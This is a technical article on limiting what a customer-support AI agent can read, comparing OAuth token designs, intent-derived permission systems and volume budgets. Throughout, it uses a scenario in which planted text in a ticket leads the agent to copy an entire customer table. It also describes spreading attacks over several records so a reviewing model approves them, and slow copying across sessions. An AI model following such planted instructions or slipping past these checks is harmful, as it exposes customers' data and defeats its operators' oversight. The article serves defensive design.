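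Another difficulty is that each service invents its own types. Zehavi (2026), a developer at Raiffeisen Bank International, points out in the draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* that the standard gives programs no way to look up what a type requires, so developers have to agree on it privately. That is manageable between a bank and its partners, but an agent may connect to servers whose developers have never dealt with the agent's developers. The draft proposes that servers publish machine-readable descriptions of their types.

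Zehavi also proposes a new error message, `insufficient_authorization_details`, that specifies what permission a refused call needs. This helps when the read is legitimate, for example if the second charge turns out to belong to customer 4712's order. But it helps session B just as much, because the agent's software can copy each refusal into its next request. If the authorization server grants whatever the agent's software requests, the one-ticket token only slows the copying down. The authorization server must base access to customer 4712 on something other than the agent's request.

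### Trading a broad token for a narrow one

An employee cannot sign in and approve a new token for every ticket. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), define a way for a program to trade one token for another, which may be narrower and shorter-lived. In their example the new token lasts one minute. The support company could use it like this:

1. An employee gives ticket 8123 to the agent.
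2. The software around the language model sends the agent's standing token and the ticket number to the authorization server.
3. The authorization server checks the standing token, looks up the ticket's customer and issues a token for that customer's data.
4. The software attaches the new token to the model's calls and discards it when the work ends.

In step 3, the authorization server must confirm that the new permission is narrower than the old one. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that there is no standard way to do this, because the meaning of the fields differs between services. For example, permission to write may include permission to read in one service but not in another. The check is easy in the support company's case, because permission to read one customer's records is narrower than permission to read every customer's.

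The exchange leaves the standing token valid. If planted text can get the agent to use that token, session B works again, so the company should keep the token in a separate program that the model cannot reach. Revoking the standing token doesn't automatically revoke the tokens issued from it. The authorization server should require the program to prove its identity before an exchange, or a thief with one stolen token could trade it for others.

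The new token can identify both the employee and the agent acting for that employee, which Jones and colleagues call delegation. With impersonation, the alternative, the token identifies only the employee, so the resource server cannot distinguish the agent's reads from the employee's own. Delegation doesn't reduce what either session can read, but it lets an investigator see that an agent did the reading and on whose behalf.

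### Carrying the ticket number between services

The MCP server may have to fetch charges from one internal service and refunds from another. If it uses its own broad access to do so, the limit to customer 4711 no longer applies once the request leaves the MCP server. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a signed token that accompanies a request through a company's internal services. The gateway that receives the request exchanges the access token for a transaction token. Each service can check that token before answering and passes it on unchanged.

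In the draft's example, the token records an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares. For the support desk, the main contents might be:

```json
{
  "txn": "c41f-0093",
  "sub": "employee-52",
  "scope": "resolve.billing_complaint",
  "tctx": {
    "ticket": "8123",
    "customer_id": "4711"
  }
}
```

The `tctx` field holds details that must stay the same throughout the transaction. A refund service that checks it will reject a request for customer 4712, even if a fault in the MCP server produced that request.

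The draft also uses `scope` unusually, to state the purpose of the transaction as narrowly as possible. Because a central service issues and signs the token, a model cannot change the stated purpose partway through. But if that service copied the purpose from the agent's request, it has signed an unverified claim.

A transaction is usually shorter than a session. It typically starts with one request from outside, so session A's three calls would create three transactions and session B's would create 1,000. Each transaction has a unique number that links the log entries from all the services involved, but the company would still need the ticket number to link one call to the next. The tokens last minutes at most, because anyone who copies one can reuse it until it expires.

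Transaction tokens work only inside one organisation's group of systems, or trust domain. A company that keeps its customer records at Salesforce could not use its own tokens there. Inside the company, each service's developers decide how it uses a token's contents, and the draft tells services to ignore any part of a token they don't understand. A refund service not programmed to compare customer numbers will therefore answer requests about any customer.

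The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has not yet approved the draft. Tulshibagwale and colleagues published their eleventh revision in July 2026. The working group had reached consensus by November and planned to submit the draft to the IETF's steering group in December.

### Restrictions that the holder can add

In token exchange, the agent's software has to go back to the authorization server for a narrower token. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential that its holder can narrow without contacting anyone. The holder can add restrictions, called caveats, but cannot remove them.

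The method uses HMAC, a function that takes a key and a message and produces a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or work back from the code to the key. For ticket 8123, the codes form a chain:

```
s0 = HMAC(server's secret key, serial number)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "customer = 4711")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "data is account, charges or refunds")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time is before 10:15")
```

The agent receives the serial number, the three restrictions and the last code, `s3`. To add a restriction, such as "data is charges", it uses `s3` as the key for the next code. To remove the time limit, it would need `s2`, which it doesn't have and cannot work out from `s3`. The server has the secret key, so it can recompute the chain and check whether anyone has altered it.

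The server must then confirm that the request meets every restriction. If it cannot confirm one, perhaps because its code does not support the wording, it rejects the request. This is safer than ignoring unknown restrictions, because an outdated server blocks session A instead of allowing session B.

A restriction can also require proof from another service, such as confirmation from the ticket system that ticket 8123 is open. The agent's software would fetch a short-lived certificate from the ticket system and send it with each request. Once an employee closed the ticket, the software couldn't get a new one, and the agent's access would end within minutes, when the last certificate expired.

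Macaroons suit an agent that delegates part of its work to another agent, because the first agent can immediately hand over a narrower credential. But a holder doesn't have to add restrictions. If an agent starts with an unrestricted macaroon and follows instructions in a malicious ticket, it can use the macaroon without restricting it. The company's software therefore has to add the limits before the agent gets the credential, just as it has to keep the standing token away from the model in a token exchange.

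Only the service that created a macaroon can check it, because checking requires the secret key. In a talk on using macaroons with OAuth, Madden (2024) gave the lack of a standard as a reason not to adopt them.

### What the standards for agents cover

Most recent work on agents concerns who is acting and which servers they may reach. *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, an IETF draft from April 2026, adds fields for the agent and for the person or system that set it to work. The second field is optional when the agent operates independently. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format for such information because existing standards record it inconsistently.

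The Model Context Protocol still controls access through scopes, and since the November 2025 revision programs have been able to add them step by step. If a server doesn't specify the scopes it requires at first, the agent's software requests every scope the server advertises, according to spinchange's notes on the specification. General-purpose software usually has too little information about a service to choose among its scopes.

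The July 2026 revision promoted a feature for companies, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, to an official extension. It lets a company's central sign-in system decide which programs may reach which MCP servers on behalf of which users, so individual users no longer have to approve the connection, according to Descope, which sells login software. At the support company, this could keep an unapproved agent away from the customer records, but the approved agent would connect in both sessions.

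*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and concluded that the main unresolved gaps were enforcement while the agent is running and limits on aggregation. A one-ticket token addresses part of the first gap if the server checks it at every call.

### Which customer does the ticket concern?

The agent's request mentions ticket 8123, but the token has to name customer 4711. If the language model determines which customer the ticket belongs to, a malicious ticket can mislead it. An attacker might write in the ticket that the complaint concerns customer 4712, and the model might then request a token for that customer's data.

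Something other than the model should look up the customer. RFC 9396 describes a suitable mechanism called enrichment. In one of its examples, a program asks to read a medical record without knowing the record's number. The user chooses the record during approval, and the authorization server adds the number to the permission. The support company's authorization server could likewise accept a ticket number and fill in the customer from the ticket system.

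The ticket system must also get the customer's identity from a reliable source. If customer 4711 signed in before opening the ticket, the account number is probably right. If the complaint arrived by email, the sender may only have claimed to be customer 4711. If that claim is false, even a token limited to customer 4711's records would give the agent access to the wrong person's data, and the agent might include it in a reply to the impostor.

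The authorization server also has to check that someone has assigned the ticket to the agent. Otherwise an agent could read the records of every customer with an open ticket by requesting a token for each ticket in turn.

### Tasks with no list of records

Suppose a manager asks the agent to find every customer affected by a billing bug. Nobody can put those customers' numbers in a token beforehand, because the agent has yet to find out who they are.

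The company could instead describe the records by a condition. One example in RFC 9396 is a permission for photos taken at certain coordinates, which doesn't identify any particular photo. The support company could define a field for customers charged twice on a given day, and its server would return only the matching records. But someone has to understand the bug well enough to write the condition. If the manager wants to know what a group of strange bills have in common, the agent has to look at many bills before anyone can write a condition.

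The company can also split the task in two. An ordinary program searches all the charges and gives the agent only the affected customers' account numbers. The authorization server then issues a token that covers only those customers. The agent never receives the other customers' charges, but the company has to build the search program, and the search may be the work it wanted the agent to do.

Some tasks need every record. If the company is moving to a new database, a token limited to that task must still permit copying all 200,000 records, though it can exclude fields the move doesn't need and expire that night.

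Even an ordinary ticket may require records the token doesn't cover, as when the second charge belongs to another customer's order. Ibrahim and Li observe that a token's contents stay fixed once a server has issued it. The agent would therefore need a new token, and a person or a system would have to approve it. Software that writes token restrictions from the user's request could do part of this work.

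### Asking the user before each call

The usual fallback is for the agent's software to show the user the next call and wait for them to approve or refuse it. This needs no new token format, and a user who knows the task can account for unexpected circumstances that no rule covers.

The best evidence on how well this works comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default asked users before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the figure at 97 per cent. Anthropic, like Supabase, warned that users tire of such prompts.

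High acceptance doesn't prove that people are careless, since most of the commands were probably harmless. An experiment in the 2026 article tests attention more directly. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent, and once showed each of them a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

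The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an employee with real customers. Anthropic also ran the study to support a product change that replaced most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Still, the decline within sessions is a bad sign for a support desk, where an employee might see three prompts per ticket and handle dozens of tickets a day.

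Approval prompts for coding agents also leave out much of the risk here. Anthropic's software lets the agent read files without asking because reading changes nothing. That makes sense when the main danger is a deleted database, but reading customer records can itself be harmful.

People seem to look harder at larger decisions. When Claude Code presented a plan for approval, users rejected 39 per cent of the plans, compared with 3 per cent of the individual prompts. Some users may have wanted the work done differently, so the gap doesn't measure how well people spot danger, but it is a reason to ask the employee one question per ticket instead of one per call. The employee could approve a token to read customer 4711's account details, charges and refunds until 10:15, and would see another prompt only if the agent needed something else.

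## Can the permission be worked out from what the user asked?

When an employee asks the agent to resolve ticket 8123, software can try to compute a permission from that request, so that nobody has to write one by hand or approve every call. Research groups have built several such systems since 2025. They work well when the request identifies the records and less well when it is vague. They cannot distinguish an honest request from a dishonest one with the same wording.

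### The common design

The systems differ in detail, but most of them work like this:

1. The software takes the user's own message and leaves out the tickets, documents and other text that the agent reads during the task.
2. A language model turns the message into a permission, which lists the tools the agent may call and the values it may use.
3. Ordinary code checks each call against both the standing token and the new permission.

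```
permission = derive(user's message)

check(call) = allow   if the standing token allows the call and
                         the permission allows the call
              refuse  otherwise
```

Because a call has to pass both tests, the permission can narrow the token's access but never widen it. If the model writes a permission that is far too broad, the agent still has only the access the token allows. Planted text in a ticket can still mislead the agent, but it cannot change the permission, because the model that writes the permission never receives the ticket.

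*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes an early version called Conseca. In its example, Alice asks an agent to answer urgent work emails. The model writes rules that let the agent send mail only from Alice's account, only to addresses at the company, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. The rules forbid deleting anything, and each comes with a reason that a person can check.

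Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email with instructions for the agent to forward all messages about security flaws. Without rules, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task but one, in which the user had asked the agent to do whatever the urgent emails requested. The agent completed an average of 12 of 20 tasks with Conseca, compared with 14 without rules.

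The exception suggests that the user's message alone may not be enough. If the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email, the details are in the email, which the model writing the rules isn't allowed to see. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the permission change during the work. Suppose the email asks the agent to summarize recent messages and post the summary on Slack. Once the agent has read it, a model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the old permission with the new one. The change takes effect at once if it only removes access, but needs approval if it adds any.

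On AgentDojo, the test of planted instructions, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. Only 6 per cent of the changes needed approval.

### A certificate for each request

Zhu and Wang call their permission an intent certificate. When a user asks their example agent, which can also export records, to show and summarise those of the current period, the certificate contains, in simplified form:

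```
kinds of action:  read, summarise
records:          current period only
effects:          no export, no changes to data
expires:          five minutes after issue
```

The certificate also identifies the user and the program, so that another program cannot use it, and includes a fingerprint of the request. A gateway between the agent and the company's data first uses the certificate to remove the export tool from the list that the agent's model receives. It then checks each call, refusing any export the model requests by name anyway and any read that goes outside the period.

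The second check is necessary because an agent can misuse a tool that it needs. Zhu and Wang gave three models 54 tasks containing attacks. With every tool visible, the models proposed unsafe calls in 50 to 93 per cent of the tasks. With the unneeded tools hidden, they still did so in 44 to 70 per cent, and the second check stopped the remaining unsafe calls. Hiding tools would achieve even less in the support company, since sessions A and B both use `read_customers`.

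A request with several stages gets several certificates. If a user asks the agent to find duplicate records, show them, and delete the one the user picks, the first certificate covers only finding and showing the records. After the user picks one, the gateway issues a second certificate that permits deleting only that record.

Zhu and Wang first tested the gateway without a language model on 176 invented tasks, 74 of which contained an attack or an ambiguous request. With only the standing permission, the gateway either left an unneeded dangerous tool visible or accepted a call that went beyond the request in all 74. With certificates, it did neither. But Zhu and Wang wrote the certificates for the main comparison as well as the tasks, so the test shows that the gateway can enforce a correct certificate, which is easier than producing one.

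The harder test had 306 trials, in which three models each attempted 34 tasks three times. The models both wrote the certificates and chose the calls. In the 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, no unsafe action was completed. But in 40 of them, the gateway accepted a draft of an action the user had not asked for and saved it for a person to review. The rate was 9 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B, 24 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B and 27 per cent for Qwen3-Next-80B. In 24 of the 40 cases, the agent had inflated the amount in a request to create a record, and the certificate's limits were missing or too weak to exclude the inflated amount.

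The agents completed no unsafe actions, but this is weaker evidence for the certificates than it seems. The gateway already saved risky changes as drafts before Zhu and Wang added certificates, and they did not run the same trials without them. The agents also finished too little to have many chances to do harm. They completed none of the 108 harmless tasks. They produced an acceptable draft in 36 and failed in most of the others because they wrote malformed calls.

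Drafts are also less useful for the support company than for a bank, because a person can review a payment before it happens but a read has no such stage. If the certificate allows too much, the server returns the records immediately.

### Servers that work out which call to expect

Sharma and colleagues put the check in the servers that hold the data, so that it works even if an attacker controls the agent. They call their system PAuth. In one example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account if the balance is over $1,000:

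1. The user signs the text of the request, and the agent's software sends it to both servers.
2. A language model at each server translates the request into a short program. Ordinary code extracts from it the call that this server should receive. At Chase, this is a transfer to the user's Citi account of a quarter of the balance Citi reports, provided that the balance exceeds $1,000.
3. The agent requests the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in what the paper calls an envelope, a signed record of the value and the call that produced it.
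4. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase's server verifies Citi's signature, repeats the calculation and makes the transfer.

If the agent asks for $301 instead, or names another recipient, Chase's server asks the user whether to allow that particular transfer.

This avoids the problem that nobody can write the amount into a scope beforehand. The support company could treat the customer number the same way. The ticket system would sign a statement that ticket 8123 belongs to customer 4711, and the customer-records server would accept only that number.

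Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, travel, office work, messaging and shopping. It accepted all 100 without asking the user anything. The researchers also made 634 calls that departed from the tasks by changing an amount or recipient, using a different tool, or skipping a condition. PAuth blocked all of them, but "blocked" means that the server asks the user, so protection ultimately depends on the user's answer.

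PAuth accepted all 100 tasks only after the researchers had reworded the unclear requests. With the original wording, it still blocked all 634 altered calls, but it accepted only 71 of the tasks and asked the user about the other 29. For example, one task told the agent to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels", and the reworded version names the two channels. Sharma and colleagues regard ambiguity as a separate problem and suggest that an agent restate the task for the user to confirm, as a travel agent reads back an itinerary.

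PAuth also limits the agent to what the request implies, which may be more than the minimum it needs to read. In one banking task, the user wants to return a small payment to a friend. The program derived from the request fetches the ten most recent transactions to find the friend's account number, so the agent can see the other nine. If a customer-records server could only return customers in pages of 200, a faithful program for finding one customer by name might have to page through the table, and PAuth would then authorise session B's calls.

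Each server needs a language model, which cost between 0.2 and 3.8 cents per task in the tests. Each server also receives the full text of the request. Sharing that text matters little within the support company, but it matters more if the text describes a customer's complaint and one of the servers belongs to another firm.

### Permissions from more than the request

A user's message rarely contains all the details needed to set a permission. "Resolve ticket 8123" doesn't specify a tool, a format for customer numbers or the order of the steps. Three systems from late 2026 supply the missing details in different ways.

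*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes IntentCap, a system that builds a permission from four sources: the user's request, workflow instructions, tool descriptions, and the results of earlier calls. Each source may supply only certain parts of the permission. Suppose a user asks an agent to copy the tables from two PDF files into spreadsheets and report a problem in a named software repository. The PDFs may supply the contents of the tables, but only the user may supply the name of the repository. If hidden text in a PDF names a different repository, IntentCap blocks the call.

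To test whether the separation was necessary, Zheng and colleagues merged the four sources into one. The check then accepted 94 per cent of the calls it should have refused. They were replaying recorded events, however, and have not yet tested attackers who adapt to the system.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) also tracks where values come from. For each value in a call, the permission requires a match with either the user's exact request or a particular field in an earlier result, or it leaves the agent free to choose. It can also restrict the order of calls and how often the agent may use a tool. For ticket 8123, it could require the customer number to come from the ticket's customer field, so a number typed into the text of the complaint would fail.

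The origin checks provide most of the protection. In a test with Llama 3.3, attacks succeeded in 5.1 per cent of cases against the full system and in 24 per cent when Li and colleagues removed these checks.

*PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) determines by experiment which tools a task needs. It runs tasks in an isolated test environment, removes tools, and checks whether the agent can still finish. In one example, the agent has to find a failed software release in the logs and report it. Agents with full access used a command-line tool in 31 per cent of runs, but agents without it succeeded about as often, so using a tool does not mean the task requires it. PRISM groups similar tasks into roles, each with its own set of tools. A small model then reads a new task's description and assigns the task to a role.

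| System | Where the permission comes from | What it limits | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAuth | Each server's translation of the request | The exact values in each call | Accepted 100 of 100 reworded tasks; blocked 634 of 634 altered calls |
| IntentCap | The request, workflow instructions, tool descriptions and earlier results | Which source may supply each value | No unsafe call accepted in 3,746 replayed events; 2,554 of 2,556 checks on correct behaviour passed |
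| ToolFence | The request and approved tool descriptions, with later additions by a reviewing model | Values, order of calls and number of uses | With Qwen3-max, successful attacks fell from 21.2% to 0 on AgentDojo, and from 76.3% to 29.4% when spread over many steps |
| PRISM | Trials with tools removed, then the task description | Which tools the agent has | 78.3% fewer tools per role; risky actions under attack in 6.1% of cases, against 58.2% with full access |

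These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because the researchers used different models and counted different things. For example, Shi and colleagues tested Progent on the AgentDojo benchmark and found that 1.0 per cent of attacks succeeded. Luo and colleagues tested it on the same benchmark with rules they had written themselves, and found that agents took at least one high-risk action in 20.5 per cent of cases.

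The tests also reveal little about over-reading. In two of PRISM's three sets of tasks, a high-risk tool was one that wrote data, sent it out or ran commands, so an agent that read an entire customer table would not have counted as a failure. PRISM limits which tools an agent can use, not which records it can read, so it would give `read_customers` to both session A and session B. ToolFence exempts reads from its limit on the number of uses, so it could stop session B only through the customer numbers.

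### When the model derives the wrong permission

Models are better at recognising what kind of action a user wants than at identifying the records. Zhu and Wang had three models each write certificates for 55 requests. The models chose the right kinds of action for 73 to 85 per cent of the requests, but specified the right records for only 18 to 58 per cent. This is a serious weakness for the support company, because its two sessions are both reads and differ only in the records they read. It is another reason to have ordinary code, not the model, look up the ticket's customer.

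The employee will notice a permission that is too narrow because it causes a refusal, but one that is too broad lets the work go ahead, so the error may stay hidden until an attack exploits it. Sharma and colleagues argue that their system's errors will nearly always be harmless, because a mistranslated request would allow a theft only if the faulty rule happened to match the thief's account number and amount.

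That is convincing for payments, where a rule must include a specific recipient and amount, but less so for reads, where a rule can be too broad without any coincidence. If the model translates a request into a program that lists all customers and then picks one, the resulting rule permits reading the whole list.

The user's message may also contain text the user didn't write. An employee might paste in a customer's complaint, along with any instruction planted in it. IntentCap therefore refuses to take destinations or approvals from text whose origin is unclear. Conseca's developers must also choose how much other information to trust. With a list of real work addresses, for instance, the model can write tighter rules, but Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that even an email address can be long enough to hide an instruction.

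### Refused work and later additions

Strict permissions also block legitimate work. Zhu and Wang re-scored their trials as if the gateway had required precise limits. Unsafe drafts fell from 40 to none, but useful drafts fell from 36 to 15. They devised the stricter rules after seeing what went wrong, so the rules might do worse on new tasks.

Agents complete more tasks when the system can add permissions during the work. Li and colleagues found that agents under attack completed 40.1 per cent of their tasks with no defence and 44.3 per cent with ToolFence. When they stopped ToolFence from adding permissions later, the rate fell to 35.8 per cent, so the fixed permission reduced task completion more than the attacks had.

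But every addition needs a decision, and the reason for it often comes from text that the user didn't write. In ToolFence, a separate model decides. Li and colleagues found that attackers can spread instructions over several records until a harmful action looks like a necessary step, and the reviewing model may then approve it. This is partly why 29.4 per cent of the long attacks still succeeded. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises a similar concern about Progent, whose updates depend on how well a prompt instructs the model, and recommends that a second, isolated model evaluate those updates.

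Progent's solver identifies every change that adds access, whatever the model proposes, but it cannot determine whether the task justifies the change. A company can have a person decide, but that person may be as inattentive as the testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. The company can also have the software approve every addition automatically, which removes the protection, or refuse every addition, which blocks tasks that need more access.

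### Four requests to the support agent

How much a derived permission helps depends on the request. Suppose that employees type the following into the support company's agent:

1. "Resolve ticket 8123."
2. "Look into our billing complaints."
3. "Export all customer records for the auditor." The auditor has asked this employee for them.
4. "Export all customer records for the auditor." This employee plans to sell them.

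The first request contains nearly everything the system needs to work out the permission. The ticket system identifies the customer as 4711, and a company rule for billing complaints can limit the data to account details, charges and refunds. Session A stays within these limits, and session B is blocked as soon as it tries to read another customer's records. If the second charge turns out to belong to customer 4712's order, the permission has to be extended, but the employee can understand and answer a question about one more customer.

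The second request has several reasonable meanings. Suppose the company has 40 open billing complaints and closed another 3,000 over the past year, each from a different customer. An employee who wants to know what came in this morning needs a few of them, while one looking for a pattern may need them all. A permission for 40 customers might block the second employee's work, but one for 3,040 would let the agent read far more than the first employee wanted. The wording of the request doesn't show which is right.

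Zhu and Wang's method of separate certificates could solve this problem. The first certificate would let the agent list the complaints by date and subject without opening any customer's record. The employee would then choose which complaints to pursue, and the gateway would issue a second certificate for those customers. The employee would have to answer one question, and the method works only if they can tell from the list which complaints matter.

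The other systems have more trouble. ToolFence could require every customer number to come from the list of complaints, but if the list includes closed complaints, the agent could read all 3,040 customers' records. PAuth's programs cannot contain open-ended loops, so the server's model would have to write out each read before it knew how many complaints there were. PAuth would probably ask the employee about many of the calls. Vague requests also led to the most unneeded calls in *OVERACT*, so the permission is likely to be loosest for the requests where agents most need a limit.

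The third request is broad but clear. The permission has to cover all 200,000 records, as a token for the database move does, so session B's calls become legitimate. Zhu and Wang class exports as high-risk, so their gateway would ask for confirmation before this export began.

The fourth request produces the same permission as the third. If the two employees have the same job and the same access, the system has no other information to distinguish the requests. Asking for confirmation doesn't help if the question goes to the person who made the request. A better model wouldn't help either, because even a perfect interpretation of the words would be the same for both requests.

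In one test set, ToolFence wrongly allowed five of the 285 calls it should have refused. All five came from a single task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. Because the number came from the user, it passed the origin check. Li and colleagues call this an intrinsic limitation of checking where values come from.

The designs assume that the user is honest, or at least that the user's standing access is safe. Sharma and colleagues rely on the user to review every task carefully before submitting it. Zhu and Wang include a malicious user among their threats, but they defend against one by ensuring that no request can exceed the user's standing permission. That stops an employee who has no right to export records, but not one whose job includes exporting them.

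To separate the third request from the fourth, the company needs a fact the employee doesn't control. It could require someone in the finance department to register the audit, or a second person to approve the export. The dishonest employee would then need a real audit or an accomplice. But an employee assigned to a real audit could still sell a copy of the file.

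## Can volume limits and audits catch what the scope allows?

An agent's calls show how much data it reads but not why, so a company can limit the amount without knowing the purpose. It can also search its logs afterwards for reads that no ticket accounts for, or for sessions that look unusual. These methods work well against session B, which copies 200,000 records in half an hour, but much less well against someone who copies a few customers' records at a time.

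### What should a limit count?

The simplest limit is a cap on the size of each reply, such as Salesforce's limit of 2,000 records. At that size, an agent needs only 100 requests to copy the support company's whole table. To stop this, the server or a gateway has to keep a running total of the records returned during the session.

*FactGate* (Wu, 2026) points out that the obvious units for that total all miscount. Counting calls gives a request for one customer the same weight as a request for 200. Counting rows corrects that, but an average over all 200,000 customers' balances counts as a single row. A byte count changes with the format of the reply.

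Simple counters also count data the agent already has. If the connection fails and the agent repeats its request for customer 4711's charges, the counter goes up twice. A company can raise the cap to allow for retries, but that also raises the amount of data a thief can take.

A cumulative budget avoids this by limiting how much distinct data one task may obtain across all its calls. For the `read_customers` tool, a list of the customer numbers already read is enough to track the budget, because repeated reads don't lengthen it. Counting is harder when an agent writes its own database queries, because a result such as a total or an average contains no customer numbers.

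### Three budgets for one task

Wu designed FactGate for agents that write their own queries. A person approves a task along with three budgets, which limit:

- the distinct values returned to the agent
- the distinct stored rows and values used to work out the answers
- the distinct questions answered, counting each condition tested and each combination of a query and its answer

An average over the whole table uses little of the budget for returned values but much of the budget for stored data. In one of Wu's tests, a query returned three rows that drew on 1.2 million stored facts.

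FactGate handles each query in four steps:

1. It runs the query but holds back the answer.
2. It lists the facts of each kind behind the answer.
3. It ignores any that the task has already paid for.
4. If the rest fit within all three budgets, it charges them and releases the answer. Otherwise it refuses the whole query.

Wu gives an example using a five-row table with columns for identity number, department and amount. The budgets are 6 returned values, 12 stored facts and 7 questions. The agent first asks for the identity numbers and amounts in department S. Three rows match, so the query returns 6 values. FactGate counts four stored facts for each matching row (the row itself, the department that the condition tested and the two returned values), which makes 12. The condition and the query with its answer count as 2 questions.

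| Query | New values returned | New stored facts | New questions | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity numbers and amounts in department S | 6 | 12 | 2 | 6, 12, 2 |
| The same data, as one query for each column | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6, 12, 4 |
| A page with two of the same rows | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6, 12, 5 |
| The first query again, but only amounts over 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6, 12, 7 |
| An exact repeat of an earlier query | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6, 12, 7 |
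| Data from department T | Refused | Refused | Refused | 6, 12, 7 |

Splitting a query, paging through it or repeating it therefore gets the agent no extra data. Handing work to sub-agents doesn't help either, because they all draw on the same three budgets. With separate budgets, ten sub-agents could take ten times as much. FactGate also refuses requests for department T when they come from a sub-agent.

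Wu compared FactGate's budgets with simpler caps by replaying a fixed series of 100 queries, many of which asked for the same data in different ways. Each cap was 70 per cent of the series' total, measured in the unit that the cap limited. The answers still drew on all 18 stored facts used by the full series when the cap was on rows or queries, compared with 12 under FactGate's budgets.

### What FactGate costs and leaves open

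FactGate accepts only queries whose facts it can count exactly, so it rejects, for example, those with conditions joined by "or". After fixing the design, Wu tested it on queries that a language model had written for 40 new questions. FactGate accepted 22 (55 per cent). Wu judges that 11 of the 18 failures need only more programming, while 6 need new counting rules.

Queries through FactGate took about 22 to 144 times as long as the same queries sent directly to the database. The highest ratio came from a tiny query that took 0.13 seconds instead of about a thousandth of a second, a delay a support agent could tolerate. The slowest query took 3.8 seconds and returned 100,000 rows. A more serious obstacle is that FactGate works on fixed copies of the data, which a reporting system produces on a schedule. An agent working on a complaint about this morning's charge might not find the charge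 in the latest copy.

The budgets also do not limit what an agent can infer. Suppose it may ask whether customer 4711's balance is above a given amount. Each answer halves the range, so 20 questions can identify one amount out of a million. Each question uses two units of the budget, one for the new condition and one for the query with its answer. Wu's default budget of 128 therefore allows 64 questions, enough to recover any 64-bit number. This matters when a single figure is the secret, though nobody would copy a whole table this way.

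If the support company's agent can reach customer data only through `read_customers`, a list of customer numbers does most of what FactGate does. FactGate's extra features are worth having if the company also gives the agent a tool that runs any query it writes, like the one Supabase's server provides.

### Limits learned from past work

Somebody still has to choose the limits. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) take them from records of similar tasks. They argue that a system should estimate the risk of each action, add up the risk over the task and compare the total with a threshold.

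As built, RATION uses separate counts instead of a single risk score. It counts tool calls, calls that change data or contact an outside party, and tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It sets each limit at a level that 95 per cent of past runs of the same kind stayed within.

When an agent reaches one of these limits, RATION holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider. It then raises the limit by half, and the agent may propose the same call again. If the limit for a support ticket starts at eight calls, it would interrupt Session B's 1,000 calls only 12 times. An agent that concludes it needs the whole table could continue after each interruption.

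A firm limit at the same level would block honest sessions. Suppose the support company runs ten agents and each handles 300 tickets a day, one per session. If 5 per cent of honest sessions exceed the limit, it would stop 150 of the 3,000 daily sessions, so the choice to warn first is understandable.

RATION does block outright any call to a tool outside the list for that kind of task, and any call that breaks a limit in the user's request, such as a named recipient or a maximum number of emails. These blocks account for most of the protection. On AgentDyn, a test of planted instructions, limits from the request cut the share of successful attacks from 53.7 to 9.1 per cent. Adding the tool list cut it to 5.9 per cent, and adding the learned counts cut it to 1.4 per cent. In one part of DTap, a harder test, the learned counts did not change the share of successful attacks.

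Du and colleagues also tested two situations with no attacker. In one, a web page the user had asked for was missing. Unprotected agents did something unsafe, such as trying addresses nobody had asked them to visit, in 83 per cent of runs, while agents with RATION did so in none.

None of these tests measured how much data the agents read, and RATION has no separate count for reads. The support company would have to add its own count of distinct customers, and Du and colleagues expect companies to add such measures.

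### How long does slow copying take?

With a cap of 20 customers per session, a thief needs 10,000 sessions to copy 200,000 records. Reading the records one at a time, at 1.8 seconds per call, takes 100 hours with or without the cap. The cap slows the thief down only if sessions are hard to start. If every new conversation counts as a new session, the agent can start another after each batch of 20. The thief would need 10,000 tickets if each session required one that somebody had assigned to the agent.

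FactGate has the same weakness, because every newly approved task gets fresh budgets. Wu relies on the people who approve tasks to notice when someone has split one job into many. A support desk that approves 3,000 tasks a day would probably automate approval, leaving no one to notice the split.

The company can add limits that apply across sessions. For example, it could cap each agent at 400 customers a day, above the usual 300, and later cap all ten agents together at 3,500 a day.

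| Limits in force | Time to copy all 200,000 records |
|---|---|
| 20 customers per session | 100 hours |
| Also 400 a day per agent, with one agent copying | 500 days |
| Also 400 a day per agent, with all ten copying | 50 days |
| Also 3,500 a day for all agents together, with all ten copying | 58 days |
| The same limits, while the desk still serves 3,000 customers a day | 400 days |

The shared cap works best when the desk is busy, because legitimate work uses up most of it. But one misled agent can use up the spare allowance in the morning and leave the others unable to finish their tickets in the afternoon, though the company would at least find out that something was wrong.

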